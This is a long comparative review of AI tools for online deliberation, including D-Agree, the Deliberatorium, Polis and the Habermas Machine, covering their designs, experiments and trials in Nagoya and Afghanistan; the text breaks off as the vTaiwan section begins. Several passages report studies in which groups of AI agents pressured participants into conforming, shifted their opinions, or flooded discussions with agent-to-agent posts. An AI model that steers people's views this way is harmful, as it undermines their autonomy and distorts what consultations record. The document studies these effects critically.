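# Takayuki Ito's D-Agree compared with Polis, vTaiwan and other AI deliberation tools

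## What each system asks of people and what its software does

D-Agree is one of several tools for online deliberation, in which people give and weigh reasons before a group decides. A software agent acts as facilitator, which means it prompts and steers the discussion without deciding its outcome. Takayuki Ito, a computer scientist now at Kyoto University, developed D-Agree with colleagues there and at the Nagoya Institute of Technology. In 2018, the city of Nagoya used it to gather residents' opinions on a long-term plan.

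Participants in the Deliberatorium, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), build a shared map of arguments. Users of Polis, an open-source web application, vote on one another's short statements. vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, used Polis alongside other methods. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, uses large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from text to read and write it, to draft a statement that a whole group might accept. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, lists Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, among the organisations that have used Polis. Such consultations are relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions and values of the people they serve, because alignment requires finding out what those values are.

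### From human facilitators to a software agent

Large online discussions are hard to run even when everyone behaves well. At a town meeting, one person speaks at a time and the whole room follows a single thread. Ito (2018) points out in *Toward Agent-based Large-scale Decision Support System* that an online discussion branches into many threads, replies may arrive hours apart, and nobody can see who is listening. Just reading the posts becomes a burden. Mark Klein, the MIT researcher behind the Deliberatorium, writes on the website Management Innovation eXchange that the chip maker Intel ran a forum that drew 1,000 posts from 300 people, and its analysts spent more than 160 hours summarising them. The posts were so repetitive that many of the ideas in the report came from the analysts themselves.

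Ito first kept human facilitators and gave them better tools. COLLAGREE, which his group launched in 2013, was a web forum run by facilitators. The software estimated whether a thread leaned towards agreement, highlighted keywords and drew a tree of the replies. It also gave participants points for posting, replying and winning agreement. Posts that echoed established keywords earned more points towards the end of a discussion, when the facilitators wanted opinions to converge. Ito reported no "flaming" (abusive posting) in more than ten public experiments, and he suspected that the facilitator's presence helped prevent it.

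The arrangement worked less well as discussions grew. The 2020 paper *D-Agree* (Ito, Suzuki and colleagues) describes discussions with over a thousand opinions, in which threads tangled and overlapped in ways that facilitators never encounter face to face. The group built D-Agree in response. *Meeting the SDGs*, a 2021 paper from the same team, presents D-Agree as an upgraded COLLAGREE and identifies the move from a local computer to the cloud as the main difference. *An Agent that Facilitates Crowd Discussion* (Ito, Hadfi and Suzuki, 2021) instead identifies the facilitator as the main difference, which is surely the change that matters to participants.

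### How D-Agree turns posts into prompts

The agent uses the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), a scheme from 1970 for organising arguments. In the version that Ito's group uses, an issue is a question that needs an answer, an idea is a possible answer, and pros and cons are reasons for and against. These elements connect to form a tree.

Ito and colleagues illustrate the process with a discussion of traffic. A participant asks how to solve congestion in Nagoya, and the agent labels the post as an issue and stores it. Someone else suggests a traffic tax, which the agent labels as an idea and links to the issue. If the idea has attracted few pros, the agent posts, "What are the merits of this idea?" Each answer extends the tree of linked posts, and participants don't need to know the tree exists.

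The labels come from a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory) classifier, a neural network that processes text forwards and backwards so that it can use the context on both sides of each word. It picks out the sentences that matter and then the parts that express an issue, idea, pro or con; a further step identifies the links. The group prepared hand-labelled data from more than 38 discussions for this purpose. Agreement between the human labellers was around 0.66 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For issues, the classifier's F score, which combines how many it finds with how many of its finds are right, was above 0.80. About 88% of the proposed links were correct. Ito and colleagues attribute these figures partly to the simplicity of a scheme with only four categories.

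Around 200 rules, which the group compiled in consultation with professional facilitators, then connect the labels to messages. The agent checks for new posts once a minute and normally waits for three before responding to the latest. The team also tried a threshold of five in laboratory discussions. Ito and colleagues regard this timing as critical to participants' comfort.

The agent picks each message at random from a set of stock sentences for that type of post. One weakness is that some replies endorse the post. A reply to an idea, for example, begins "You are absolutely right" and then asks who else supports it. A human chair would be unlikely to say that about a proposed traffic tax with drivers in the room. Some posts also don't fit any of the four categories. A resident who simply describes a miserable bus journey has not offered an issue, an idea, a pro or a con. For such posts,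 the team used a generic message meant not to divert the conversation.

Dong, Ding and Ito (2024), in *An Automated Multi-Phase Facilitation Agent Based on LLM*, also complain that the rule-based agent's messages sounded unnatural and that it did little to draw in shy participants, because it could only reply to existing posts. Their replacement uses GPT-3.5, an LLM from OpenAI, and divides the discussion into phases: ice-breaking, divergence, convergence, decision and a final round of comments. The agent starts each phase by explaining what kind of contribution people should make, then replies to individual posts to encourage contributions of that kind.

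On the congestion question, such an agent would first invite people to introduce themselves and then ask for remedies. For convergence, the software instructs the LLM to summarise and classify the ideas so far. It then has the LLM choose one, perhaps the traffic tax, and give one advantage and one disadvantage in no more than 20 words. Finally, it has the LLM turn these into a message of up to 50 words that encourages participants to add their own arguments.

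The rule-based agent prompted people for the merits of a tax, whereas the newer one supplies a merit and a drawback itself and selects an idea to use as the example. People may well find an example easier to respond to than a bare question, but the agent now contributes to the substance of the discussion, not just its wording, and its choice of example could draw attention to one remedy over another.

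Ito's current programme takes this further. *HyperDemocracy*, a project outline from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which funds the work, describes multiple agents in a social network that join discussions and mediate decisions alongside people. The Takayuki Ito Laboratory in Kyoto describes agents that act on people's behalf. Ito's 2024 report to JST also mentions "virtual citizen" agents that voice opinions at workshops in the city of Saga. "Facilitator" is probably no longer the right word for software that argues a position.

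### Placing one's own posts on a map

The Deliberatorium also produces a tree of issues, ideas, pros and cons, but leaves the sorting to the participants. *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007) describes the design under the system's original name. A resident who wants a traffic tax to reduce congestion would find the congestion issue on the argument map, check whether anyone had already proposed the tax and, if not, add it as an idea. Each entry may contain only one point. A resident who favours the tax because it would pay for buses, but worries about night-shift workers, therefore has to write an idea, a pro and a con, and attach each in the right place.

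Moderators see new posts before the rest of the community. According to Klein's account on the Management Innovation eXchange, they check whether a post follows the format and help its author fix it, but do not judge its content. Participants may edit one another's posts to improve them but not to weaken them, so a person who dislikes the tax must add a counter-argument. Ratings show which ideas and arguments the community finds convincing.

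All this takes a good deal of effort. In a trial at the University of Naples, 220 master's students in engineering discussed biofuels for three weeks. About two-thirds of their posts were correctly structured at first, rising to about 85% by the end, and two part-time moderators were enough to support them. However, engineering students are not representative of the public. Cristiano Ferri Faria, who worked on the Brazilian lower house's e-Democracia site, replied to Klein that the effort of searching the map might discourage people with little technical knowledge. He added that some people only want to give a testimony, which has no obvious place in an argument map.

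Klein justifies imposing this effort partly by its effect on incentives. In *The Medium is the Message*, Klein (2025) argues that new posts in an ordinary forum bury old ones, so people exaggerate to get noticed. On a map, he argues, each idea appears once, next to competing ideas, and a contributor gains more from a persuasive argument than from an exaggerated one. His current scheme uses the terms "questions" and "answers" instead of "issues" and "ideas", and adds criteria for a good answer. Participants in a congestion debate could record that any remedy should be affordable for low-paid commuters, and rate how important that is, before they argue over the tax.

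Ito and colleagues name two differences between D-Agree and the Deliberatorium, but only the second is real. The first is that D-Agree structures discussions around issues, following IBIS, which Klein had already adopted, with the same four categories, in 2007. The second is that the Deliberatorium makes people fit their contributions to a map, while D-Agree lets them write freely and derives the structure from what they write. This determines whether people or software make the classification mistakes. An author on the Deliberatorium knows whether a remark about shift workers is an objection to the tax or a new question, whereas D-Agree's classifier has to infer this from the text and can get it wrong. Klein's group has begun to reduce this difference. In *Moderating Large Scale Online Deliberative Processes with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Babatunde, Nnanna and Klein used an LLM for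 moderators' chores such as splitting up posts that contain several ideas.

### Voting on short statements

The 2021 paper by Ito and colleagues also cites "POLIS", the Participatory On-Line Interactive System, a multi-stage method for electronic public participation that is the subject of a 2010 work by Williams. This is a different system from the Polis used by vTaiwan, which runs at Pol.is. Development of that system began in 2012, according to Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) in *Polis*. The passage therefore doesn't show how Ito's group sees vTaiwan's Polis.

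Polis does not let participants reply to one another. The convener, the person or body that runs the consultation, writes a few opening statements, such as "Nagoya should tax cars that enter the city centre." Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters, which go to other participants either immediately or after the convener approves them.

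The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and leaves out people who have voted fewer than seven times. Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing many variables into a few, then places each participant on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike lie close together. The k-means clustering algorithm divides the participants on the map into two to five opinion groups, and the software picks the number that separates them most cleanly. The software has no information about who drives and who takes the bus unless participants vote on a statement about it.

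From these groups Polis calculates a score that this comparison calls group-informed consensus; Small and colleagues use the term "group-aware consensus". For a statement s, it is

C(s) = ∏ (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2)

where A_g is the number of people in group g who agree, N_g is the number in that group who voted on the statement, passes included, and the product runs over all the groups. Each factor estimates the chance that a member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 set that estimate at one half before anyone has voted and keep a handful of early votes from pushing it to an extreme.

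Suppose 100 residents vote on two statements about congestion, and Polis has sorted them into groups of 80 and 20. The proposal to tax cars gets 72 agree votes in the large group and 4 in the small one. Overall agreement is 76%, but the score is only (73/82) × (5/22), or about 0.20. A statement that any such tax should pay for better buses gets 56 and 14 agree votes. Its overall agreement is lower, at 70%, but it scores (57/82) × (15/22), or about 0.47. Polis therefore ranks the bus statement above the tax proposal, which would come first in a simple count of agree votes.

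The formula gives a group of 20 people as much weight as a group of 80, which protects the minority from being outvoted. It also makes the result depend on where the software draws the group boundaries. If the software had split the 80 into two groups of 40, with 40 supporters of the bus statement in one and 16 in the other, the statement would have scored about 0.27 on the same votes. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number from the one Polis had reported in 42 of them. The software updates its clusters from their previous state as votes come in, so the path of the conversation affects the outcome. Gelauff says conveners should analyse the data again before they describe the groups as a finding about the public, but does not claim that the recalculated groups are more correct.

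Polis also influences which statements people get to judge. Its routing formula favours those that are new, that separate the groups or that attract agreement. Among statements that separate the groups equally well, one with ten agreements and no other votes receives 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements, by Gelauff's calculation. An idea that its first readers dislike may therefore reach few others. (The weighting has not always applied: Polis chose statements with equal probability until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.)

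Conveners also have considerable power. Those in Gelauff's sample wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and of those whose moderation policy he could establish, about half reviewed each new statement before other participants saw it. Participants are not told whether the convener has accepted their statements.

### Drafting a statement for the whole group

The essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* argues that Polis and similar tools, which have people vote on fixed sentences, capture whether people agree but little of why. It presents the Habermas Machine as a way to use the reasons people give in their own words. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions of debate. They compare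 its role to that of a "caucus mediator", who meets each party in private before proposing terms.

Participants usually work in groups of five. On the congestion question, each would spend five minutes privately writing a paragraph of 10 to 200 words. One might want a traffic tax, another might drive to a night shift, and a third might refuse to pay anything until the buses improve. An LLM takes all five paragraphs and generates candidate statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each person's paragraph to estimate how strongly they would agree with each candidate. The software turns these estimates into five predicted rankings, one per person.

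It then holds a simulated election, combining the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares candidate statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other head to head wins. If the results run in a circle, the method weighs the strength of the chains of victories. It also keeps similar statements from splitting the vote, which is useful because an LLM tends to produce several versions of much the same statement. Under a simple first-choice vote, three similar drafts in favour of the tax could split their support and lose to a single draft against it.

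The participants then rank the resulting statements themselves, and the same counting rule determines the winner. Each participant writes a private critique of the winning statement; the night-shift driver might object that it has no exemption for hours when no buses run. The LLM writes new drafts based on the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner. After another round of ranking, participants choose between the initial and the revised winner. The cycle takes about 15 minutes.

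The participants never talk to each other. They give reasons, but the software does much of the weighing, and each person sees the others' views only through the drafts it writes. It is debatable whether this is deliberation in the full sense, but the process prevents anyone from dominating the conversation, which neither D-Agree nor an ordinary forum can guarantee.

Minorities have different safeguards here than in Polis. If the choice came down to two drafts, three of the five residents could settle it. The other two would have to rely on the LLM to include their concerns and on the critique stage to restore anything it left out. Whoever runs the system could choose another counting rule, including one that gives minorities more weight. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* also notes that LLMs may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English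 or struggle to put their views into words. The real vote limits the harm from poor predictions, but people can only rank the drafts that reach them.

The table compares the designs. vTaiwan has no row because it is a consultation process that uses Polis, not a separate piece of discussion software.

| System | What people contribute | What the software does | What comes out | Who can steer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
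| D-Agree, rule-based agent | Free-text posts and replies | Labels and links posts; posts stock prompts | A discussion and a tree of issues, ideas, pros and cons | The host, who sets the topic; the authors of the rules |
| D-Agree, LLM-based agent | Posts, replies and votes, phase by phase | Guides each phase, summarises ideas, offers sample arguments | A discussion, summaries and a vote | The host; the authors of the LLM's instructions; the LLM, through its choice of examples |
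| Deliberatorium | Single points that authors place on a map, plus ratings | Stores and displays the map; collects ratings | An argument map with rated ideas | Participants, through edits and ratings; moderators, on matters of form |
| Polis | Votes and short statements | Selects statements to show; groups voters; scores consensus | Opinion groups and a ranking of statements | The convener, through opening statements, invitations and moderation; the developers, through routing and clustering |
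| Habermas Machine | Private opinions, rankings and critiques | Drafts statements, predicts and combines rankings, revises | One statement for the group | The organiser, who sets the question; the developers, through training and the counting rule |

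## Controlled experiments with AI facilitators and mediators

### D-Agree's agent and human facilitators

Ito and colleagues tested D-Agree's rule-based agent most directly in 12 online discussions, where they compared it with human facilitators. They recruited graduate students from 22 Japanese universities and split them at random into two groups of 10 or 11. Both groups discussed the same six questions about city life, such as how to prevent crime and traffic accidents, for 45 or 60 minutes each. On each question, one group had a human facilitator and the other had the agent. The students sat in one room but could not speak, and posted under nicknames. The researchers told them that a facilitator was taking part, but not whether it was a person or a program.

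The agent posted an average of 57.5 seconds after the latest participant's post, compared with 377.5 seconds for the human facilitators. It also posted more often, 33 times per discussion compared with 23.5. Participants posted about as much with the agent (123 posts per discussion) as with a human facilitator (119).

Ito and colleagues nonetheless count the experiment as support for their hypothesis that the agent leads people to post more. The figures don't support this, because the agent's entire lead comes from a single discussion, about safe places for children to grow up, which drew 205 posts with the agent and 142 with a human facilitator. Without that question, the human-led discussions had more posts, about 114 to 107. Every discussion also had a facilitator of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent draws out more posts than no facilitator at all. It does suggest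 that a fairly simple program can keep a short discussion going about as well as a person can, which would be useful to a city with more threads than facilitators.

The hypothesis is also that the agent makes contributions more varied, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants replied to ideas with 15 new issues in agent-led discussions, against 5 in human-led ones. (The paper once calls these replies "ideas", but its table and conclusion show that they were issues.) This is promising, because a new issue can move the discussion forward, as when someone answers a proposed traffic tax by asking what will happen to night-shift workers. But agent-led discussions also had more replies to ideas that fitted none of the four IBIS categories, 52 against 24.

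The paper also concludes that the agent produced more ideas per issue, but its tables indicate the opposite. With human facilitators, 28 issues raised by participants drew 34 ideas, while with the agent, 32 such issues drew 20. Human facilitators themselves raised 62 issues, which drew 116 ideas, while the agent raised 90, which drew 102.

In the questionnaires, participants gave both versions 3.68 out of 5 as a method of discussion, but they preferred the human as a facilitator. They found it easier to post with the human present (3.98 against 3.45) and thought the human more necessary (4.22 against 3.61). They rated the agent higher on how often it stepped in (3.24 against 2.51). Ito and colleagues attribute the human advantage partly to the short sessions and partly to the agent's limited language. The second explanation is plausible because the agent picks from stock sentences. An LLM-based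 agent might close some of the gap, but this experiment did not include one.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* cites a 2023 study of Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls. In that study, participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

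### The Habermas Machine and human mediators

Tessler and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the software, and preferred the software's 56% of the time.

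That is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique phase, so it tested only first drafts. The software's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, and length influenced people's ratings, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority view. The claim of greater "perceived fairness" for the software in the paper's opening summary seems to rest on the panel's judgement about the writer's own opinion.

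The critique phase improved the statements. In three further cohorts totalling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured the revision only because they had put more work into it, so the team ran another 50 groups in which some of the new drafts ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the drafts that used their critiques higher.

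People also moved closer together. The team measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one cohort the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 comparison groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not change. This is good evidence that mediated statements increase agreement in a way that exposure to other views alone does not. The evidence for AI in particular is weaker, because in an exploratory analysis human mediators produced similar convergence in the rounds they won. The convergence may result from the procedure, in which people state their views privately and then respond to a common draft.

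To see how the statements treated minorities, the team converted opinions and statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and placed each on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". Dissenters made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, more than the dissenters' share of the group. Yet participants more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The majority may have had better arguments, or a well-written compromise may make it easier to give in. The measurements are consistent with both explanations.

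Most participants came from an online recruitment site, so the team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Agreement rose again, and on five of nine questions there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The team found no significant link between these shifts and the slant of the software's statements, although a test on so few discussions could miss a modest bias. Unlike an ordinary citizens' assembly, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding.

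### What the critics dispute

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the software doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay led by Tessler, is more candid about scale. According to the essay, with a thousand people instead of five, the software might settle on bland statements, and it would be hard to tell whether some of the opinions in its summary were invented. The essay proposes dividing people into virtual tables of ten and merging their statements in stages, so that participants can inspect each step, but it reports no trial. It also raises the question of whether people would still state their views sincerely if a real political decision depended on them.

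Other critics object to the goal, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the optimisation target and the method of combining preferences each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also contend that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of public decisions.

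Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean unanimity, since a statement can record where a group disagrees and people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This answers Volpe only in part, because the software selects drafts by how much people are predicted to agree with them. A blunt account of a dispute will reach the group only if it is predicted to be more popular than a softer one. This might suit neighbours drafting a joint letter about a bus route, but it is less suitable for a council that needs to know how strongly drivers oppose a tax.

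Another objection is that participants lose something when they never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing magazine CACM, accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The experiments provide little evidence on this point because they did not measure whether participants came to trust one another.

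*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck, since participants must otherwise read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The Kyoto laboratory's agents also act on people's behalf. Tessler's results do not carry over to such systems, because the people in those experiments wrote, ranked and criticised for themselves.

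### Trials of structured discussion

The Deliberatorium has less experimental evidence behind it. The Naples trial had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students deliberated better than they would have in a forum.

Klein and Nouhayla Majdoubi (2024) later made that comparison, but only for toxicity, which they define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave. Structured discussion produced 50% fewer highly toxic posts than unstructured discussion. This fits Klein's argument that a map removes the incentive to exaggerate for attention.

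The result is encouraging, but how much a halving matters depends on the starting rate, and Klein and Majdoubi's review of 91 articles notes that overall incivility remains low online even on controversial topics. The cause is also uncertain. Finding the right place on a map takes time, which may cool tempers, and in the Deliberatorium's usual design an author knows that a moderator will see the post first. Either could reduce abuse without any change in the competition for attention. A polite discussion also does not necessarily contain better reasons.

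### Pressure from several agents

A facilitator that asks for the merits of a tax has limited influence on people's opinions. In Ito's current programme, several agents would join the discussion, and some would voice opinions. *Examining the Influence of Agents on Human Decision-Making* (Okuhara, Sugawara and colleagues, including Ito, 2023) set out to test how opinions change after agents intervene in an online debate. Other groups have run two experiments on what happens when there are several agents.

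Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social topics with one, three or five agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. They made the same arguments in every group size, so any difference had to come from the number of agents. People who faced several opposing agents shifted their views further towards the agents' position than people who faced one, and reported more pressure to conform. Agents that agreed with a participant made the participant's view more extreme. Five agents had no more effect than three, and some participants reacted against the larger group by moving further from its position. Younger people were more susceptible to the agents' influence.

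In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) had each of 127 participants chat with three agents and varied how many of the agents opposed the participant. In one condition all three opposed the participant throughout, in another only one did, and in the third one dissenting agent gradually won over the other two. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of four rounds of messages.

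Unanimous opposition produced the largest changes on factual questions, but which of the three arrangements people faced made almost no difference on questions of value. Agents in the congestion debate might therefore have more influence over whether people believe a tax would reduce traffic than over whether they think it fair. This measure counted movement in either direction, so a large change does not necessarily mean that people were persuaded. On factual questions, 46% of those facing unanimous opposition switched sides at least once, compared with 26% of those facing a single dissenter and 37% of those who watched dissent spread, but these differences were not statistically significant.

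The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Song and colleagues compared a group of agents with a single agent, whereas Lee and Lee compared patterns of agreement within a group and had no single-agent condition. Participants' explanations also suggest why pressure can backfire. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter account of the same Lee and Lee experiment, reports that people who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected coordination and kept their original view. Some dismissed agents that supported them as "yes-men".

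This suspicion is reasonable. Agreement among three residents is some evidence for their conclusion if they reached it independently, but three agents that run on the same model and draw on the same sources provide little more evidence than one would. Lee and Lee recommend showing users whether agents share sources or memory, which would be a sensible requirement for any public discussion that includes agents.

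### Willingness to take part

All these experiments studied people who had already agreed to join. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked whether AI would discourage people from joining. They surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or keeping order. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans.

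Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI performed the task, and expected lower-quality deliberation. Both effects were weaker among people who saw more benefits in AI or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and stronger among those who saw more risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation based on attitudes to AI, separate from the familiar divides by education or income. A city that consults residents through an AI facilitator could hear too little from those who distrust the technology, and no method of counting responses can recover the views of people who didn't take part.

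The survey measured stated interest in a hypothetical event in February 2025, not attendance. Still, it shows a gap in Ito's experiment, where participants didn't know which facilitator they had. Hiding this was right for comparing facilitation skills, but a city could hardly justify doing so in a public consultation. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements, although people who objected to the idea may not have signed up.

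### Why the results do not produce a ranking

The studies differ in both their comparisons and the outcomes they measure. Ito and colleagues counted posts and replies under human and automated facilitators, Tessler and colleagues measured how far people endorsed statements written by amateurs and by software, and Klein and Majdoubi counted toxic posts in discussions with and without a structure. A discussion can score well on one of these outcomes and badly on another, since a polite exchange may produce few ideas and a productive one may leave people as divided as before.

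Research in the wider field is similarly uneven. In *AI and Deliberation*, Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025) sorted 171 articles by whether they addressed civility, equality, rationality or reciprocity (people responding to one another). Of these, 115 addressed rationality, while equality and reciprocity received much less attention. They searched for the articles in 2022, before the Habermas Machine trials.

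Running all the systems on the same question with similar participants would help, but a fair trial would also need an outcome that every system could affect, such as how well people can explain the views of those they disagree with. Endorsement of a group statement and the number of replies would not work, because D-Agree's rule-based agent doesn't write a group statement and participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure never reply to one another.

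## Results from public use in Japan, Afghanistan, Indonesia and Taiwan

### Nagoya's long-term plan

Nagoya's city government used D-Agree from 1 November to 7 December 2018 to collect opinions on a draft of its long-term plan. For the first 30 days, residents discussed five themes. Staff then condensed the discussions into several concrete ideas, and residents voted on them during the final week. The site had 798 visitors, 157 of whom registered.

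Ito and colleagues report 432 submitted opinions, but by their own breakdown, human and automated facilitators wrote 144 of these. Residents wrote the other 288, fewer than two per registered person. That is a modest turnout for a city of more than two million, where a typical town meeting on the plan drew over 100 people. Ito and colleagues argue that daytime meetings attract mainly older residents and that the website reached younger ones. This is plausible, although the registration form asked for gender and neighbourhood, not age.

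In one exchange that Ito and colleagues consider a success, a resident wrote that Nagoya needed to attract more interest worldwide, and the agent replied, "What can we do to solve it?" A resident suggested television advertising, and the agent asked what that would require. A resident then proposed that the city work with television production companies. The agent's questions would have suited almost any post, but they led from a complaint to a proposal that a planner could look into.

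It is harder to tell whether the agent did better than a person, because each theme had its own facilitation arrangement.

| Theme | Facilitator | Residents' posts | Facilitators' posts | Residents' posts per facilitator post | Ideas per facilitation message | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and diversity | Human, own method | 38 | 43 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 3.4 |
| Childcare | Human, using IBIS | 35 | 21 | 1.7 | 0.88 | 3.4 |
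| Disaster prevention | Agent | 64 | 24 | 2.7 | 1.08 | 3.6 |
| City environment | Agent | 52 | 18 | 2.9 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| Appeal to industry and the world | Human and agent | 99 | 38 | 2.6 | 2.81 | 3.7 |

The three themes with an agent drew the most posts. Ito and colleagues conclude that the agent encouraged people to post, though they acknowledge that some topics naturally produce more ideas and others more questions. Residents may have had more to say about earthquakes than about human rights. Since no theme ran under two kinds of facilitation, the data cannot separate the effect of the facilitator from that of the topic. Splitting each theme between a human facilitator and the agent would have made it possible to separate them.

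The paper reports 101 ideas alongside 36 facilitation messages when a human and the agent facilitated together, a ratio of 281%, compared with 100% and 108% for the agent alone. Dividing residents' posts by facilitators' posts, a calculation made for this comparison, removes the advantage. The human and agent together score 2.6, slightly below the agent alone at 2.7 and 2.9. The combination did attract more ideas, but a question about how to make a city more attractive is likely to draw ideas anyway.

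The satisfaction scores add little evidence. They come from 20 questionnaires, according to the earlier conference paper by Ito and colleagues. If all 20 people rated every theme, the difference between 3.7 for the combination and 3.6 for disaster prevention is two points in total. The agent on its own ran both the second-highest-rated and the lowest-rated discussions. Ito and colleagues describe the effect on policy only in general terms, saying that the city analysed the opinions and used them in its decisions.

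### Afghanistan, with and without the agent

Kabul had a stronger reason to move discussion online. Haqbeen, Sahab and colleagues (2021) explain in *Using Decision Support System to Enable Crowd Identify Neighborhood Issues* that public meetings were dangerous and nearly always took place in mosques, where women and religious minorities faced restrictions on joining. The municipality agreed to use D-Agree whenever it needed to plan with residents, but this was before the Taliban took power in August 2021. In 18 months the project held 119 discussions and gained more than 12,000 members. Moving online avoided the venue problem, but only 16.9% of the members were women.

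*Conversational AI as a Facilitator Improves Participant Engagement and Problem-Solving* (Sahab, Haqbeen and Ito, 2024) describes a trial the team ran in Kabul, Herat, Mazar-i-Sharif, Kandahar and Jalalabad a few months after the takeover. Facebook advertisements invited people to discuss their city's opportunities and challenges. The team left the agent off for 15 days from 12 January 2022, then ran it for another 15. The first period provided a comparison without any facilitator, which the Japanese student experiment lacked.

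The trial had 749 participants. The researchers did not ask for personal details, because asking might have frightened people away at such a time, but they estimated from nicknames that 82% were men and 15% women. Posts per participant rose significantly overall once the agent was on. The rise was significant in Herat, Mazar-i-Sharif and Jalalabad, but not in Kabul or Kandahar. Participants also posted more ideas, pros and cons, but the number of issues did not change significantly.

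These results are encouraging, but the design leaves several other explanations open. The researchers did not randomly assign people to discussions with or without the agent, and every city used the agent in the second phase. Anything else that changed between the two fortnights could have produced the increase. The analysis treats the participants in each phase as separate groups, so the later advertisements may just have reached more talkative people. The three highest scorers across both phases also received a certificate, and D-Agree awards points for posting, so competition may have picked up towards the end. If two or three cities had started with the agent, the researchers could have checked whether the increase still occurred in the second fortnight or moved to the first.

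The figures for ideas, pros and cons are also unreliable because D-Agree itself classified the posts, including replies to its own agent's prompts. An increase in pros may show only that people answered the agent's questions, which is some evidence that the prompts work but not that people reasoned better. If the classifier tends to mislabel replies to prompts, that would inflate the result. Human coders who didn't know which phase a post came from would have given a more reliable count.

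Sahab and colleagues describe the increase as a sign of more informed and inclusive decision-making, but the trial measured neither quality, and the participants had no decision to make.

### Several agents in Indonesia

Ito's annual report to JST for fiscal 2024 describes trials of 300 to 500 people at several institutions in Indonesia, in which several agents with different abilities joined the same discussion. Across four trials, some participants changed their opinions after discussion with the agents, and some agreed with an opinion an agent had put forward. Ito takes this as evidence that having agents take part is worthwhile.

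An agent that changes people's minds may help a group trying to solve a problem, but a city that wants to know what residents think has a problem if its own software has changed their views. This is a practical concern because, in the laboratory, several agents exerted more pressure than one. The report gives no figures for how many people changed their views or in which direction.

Ito also reports that the agents' discussions among themselves discouraged people from taking part, which is probably the most useful result of the trials. Agents can reply within seconds at any hour, so a few of them could fill a thread before most residents have read it. This adds to the overload that D-Agree was meant to relieve, and a city would at least need to limit how often agents reply to one another.

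### How vTaiwan handled Uber

vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. That December, a government minister asked g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers that had supported the protests, to build a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy.

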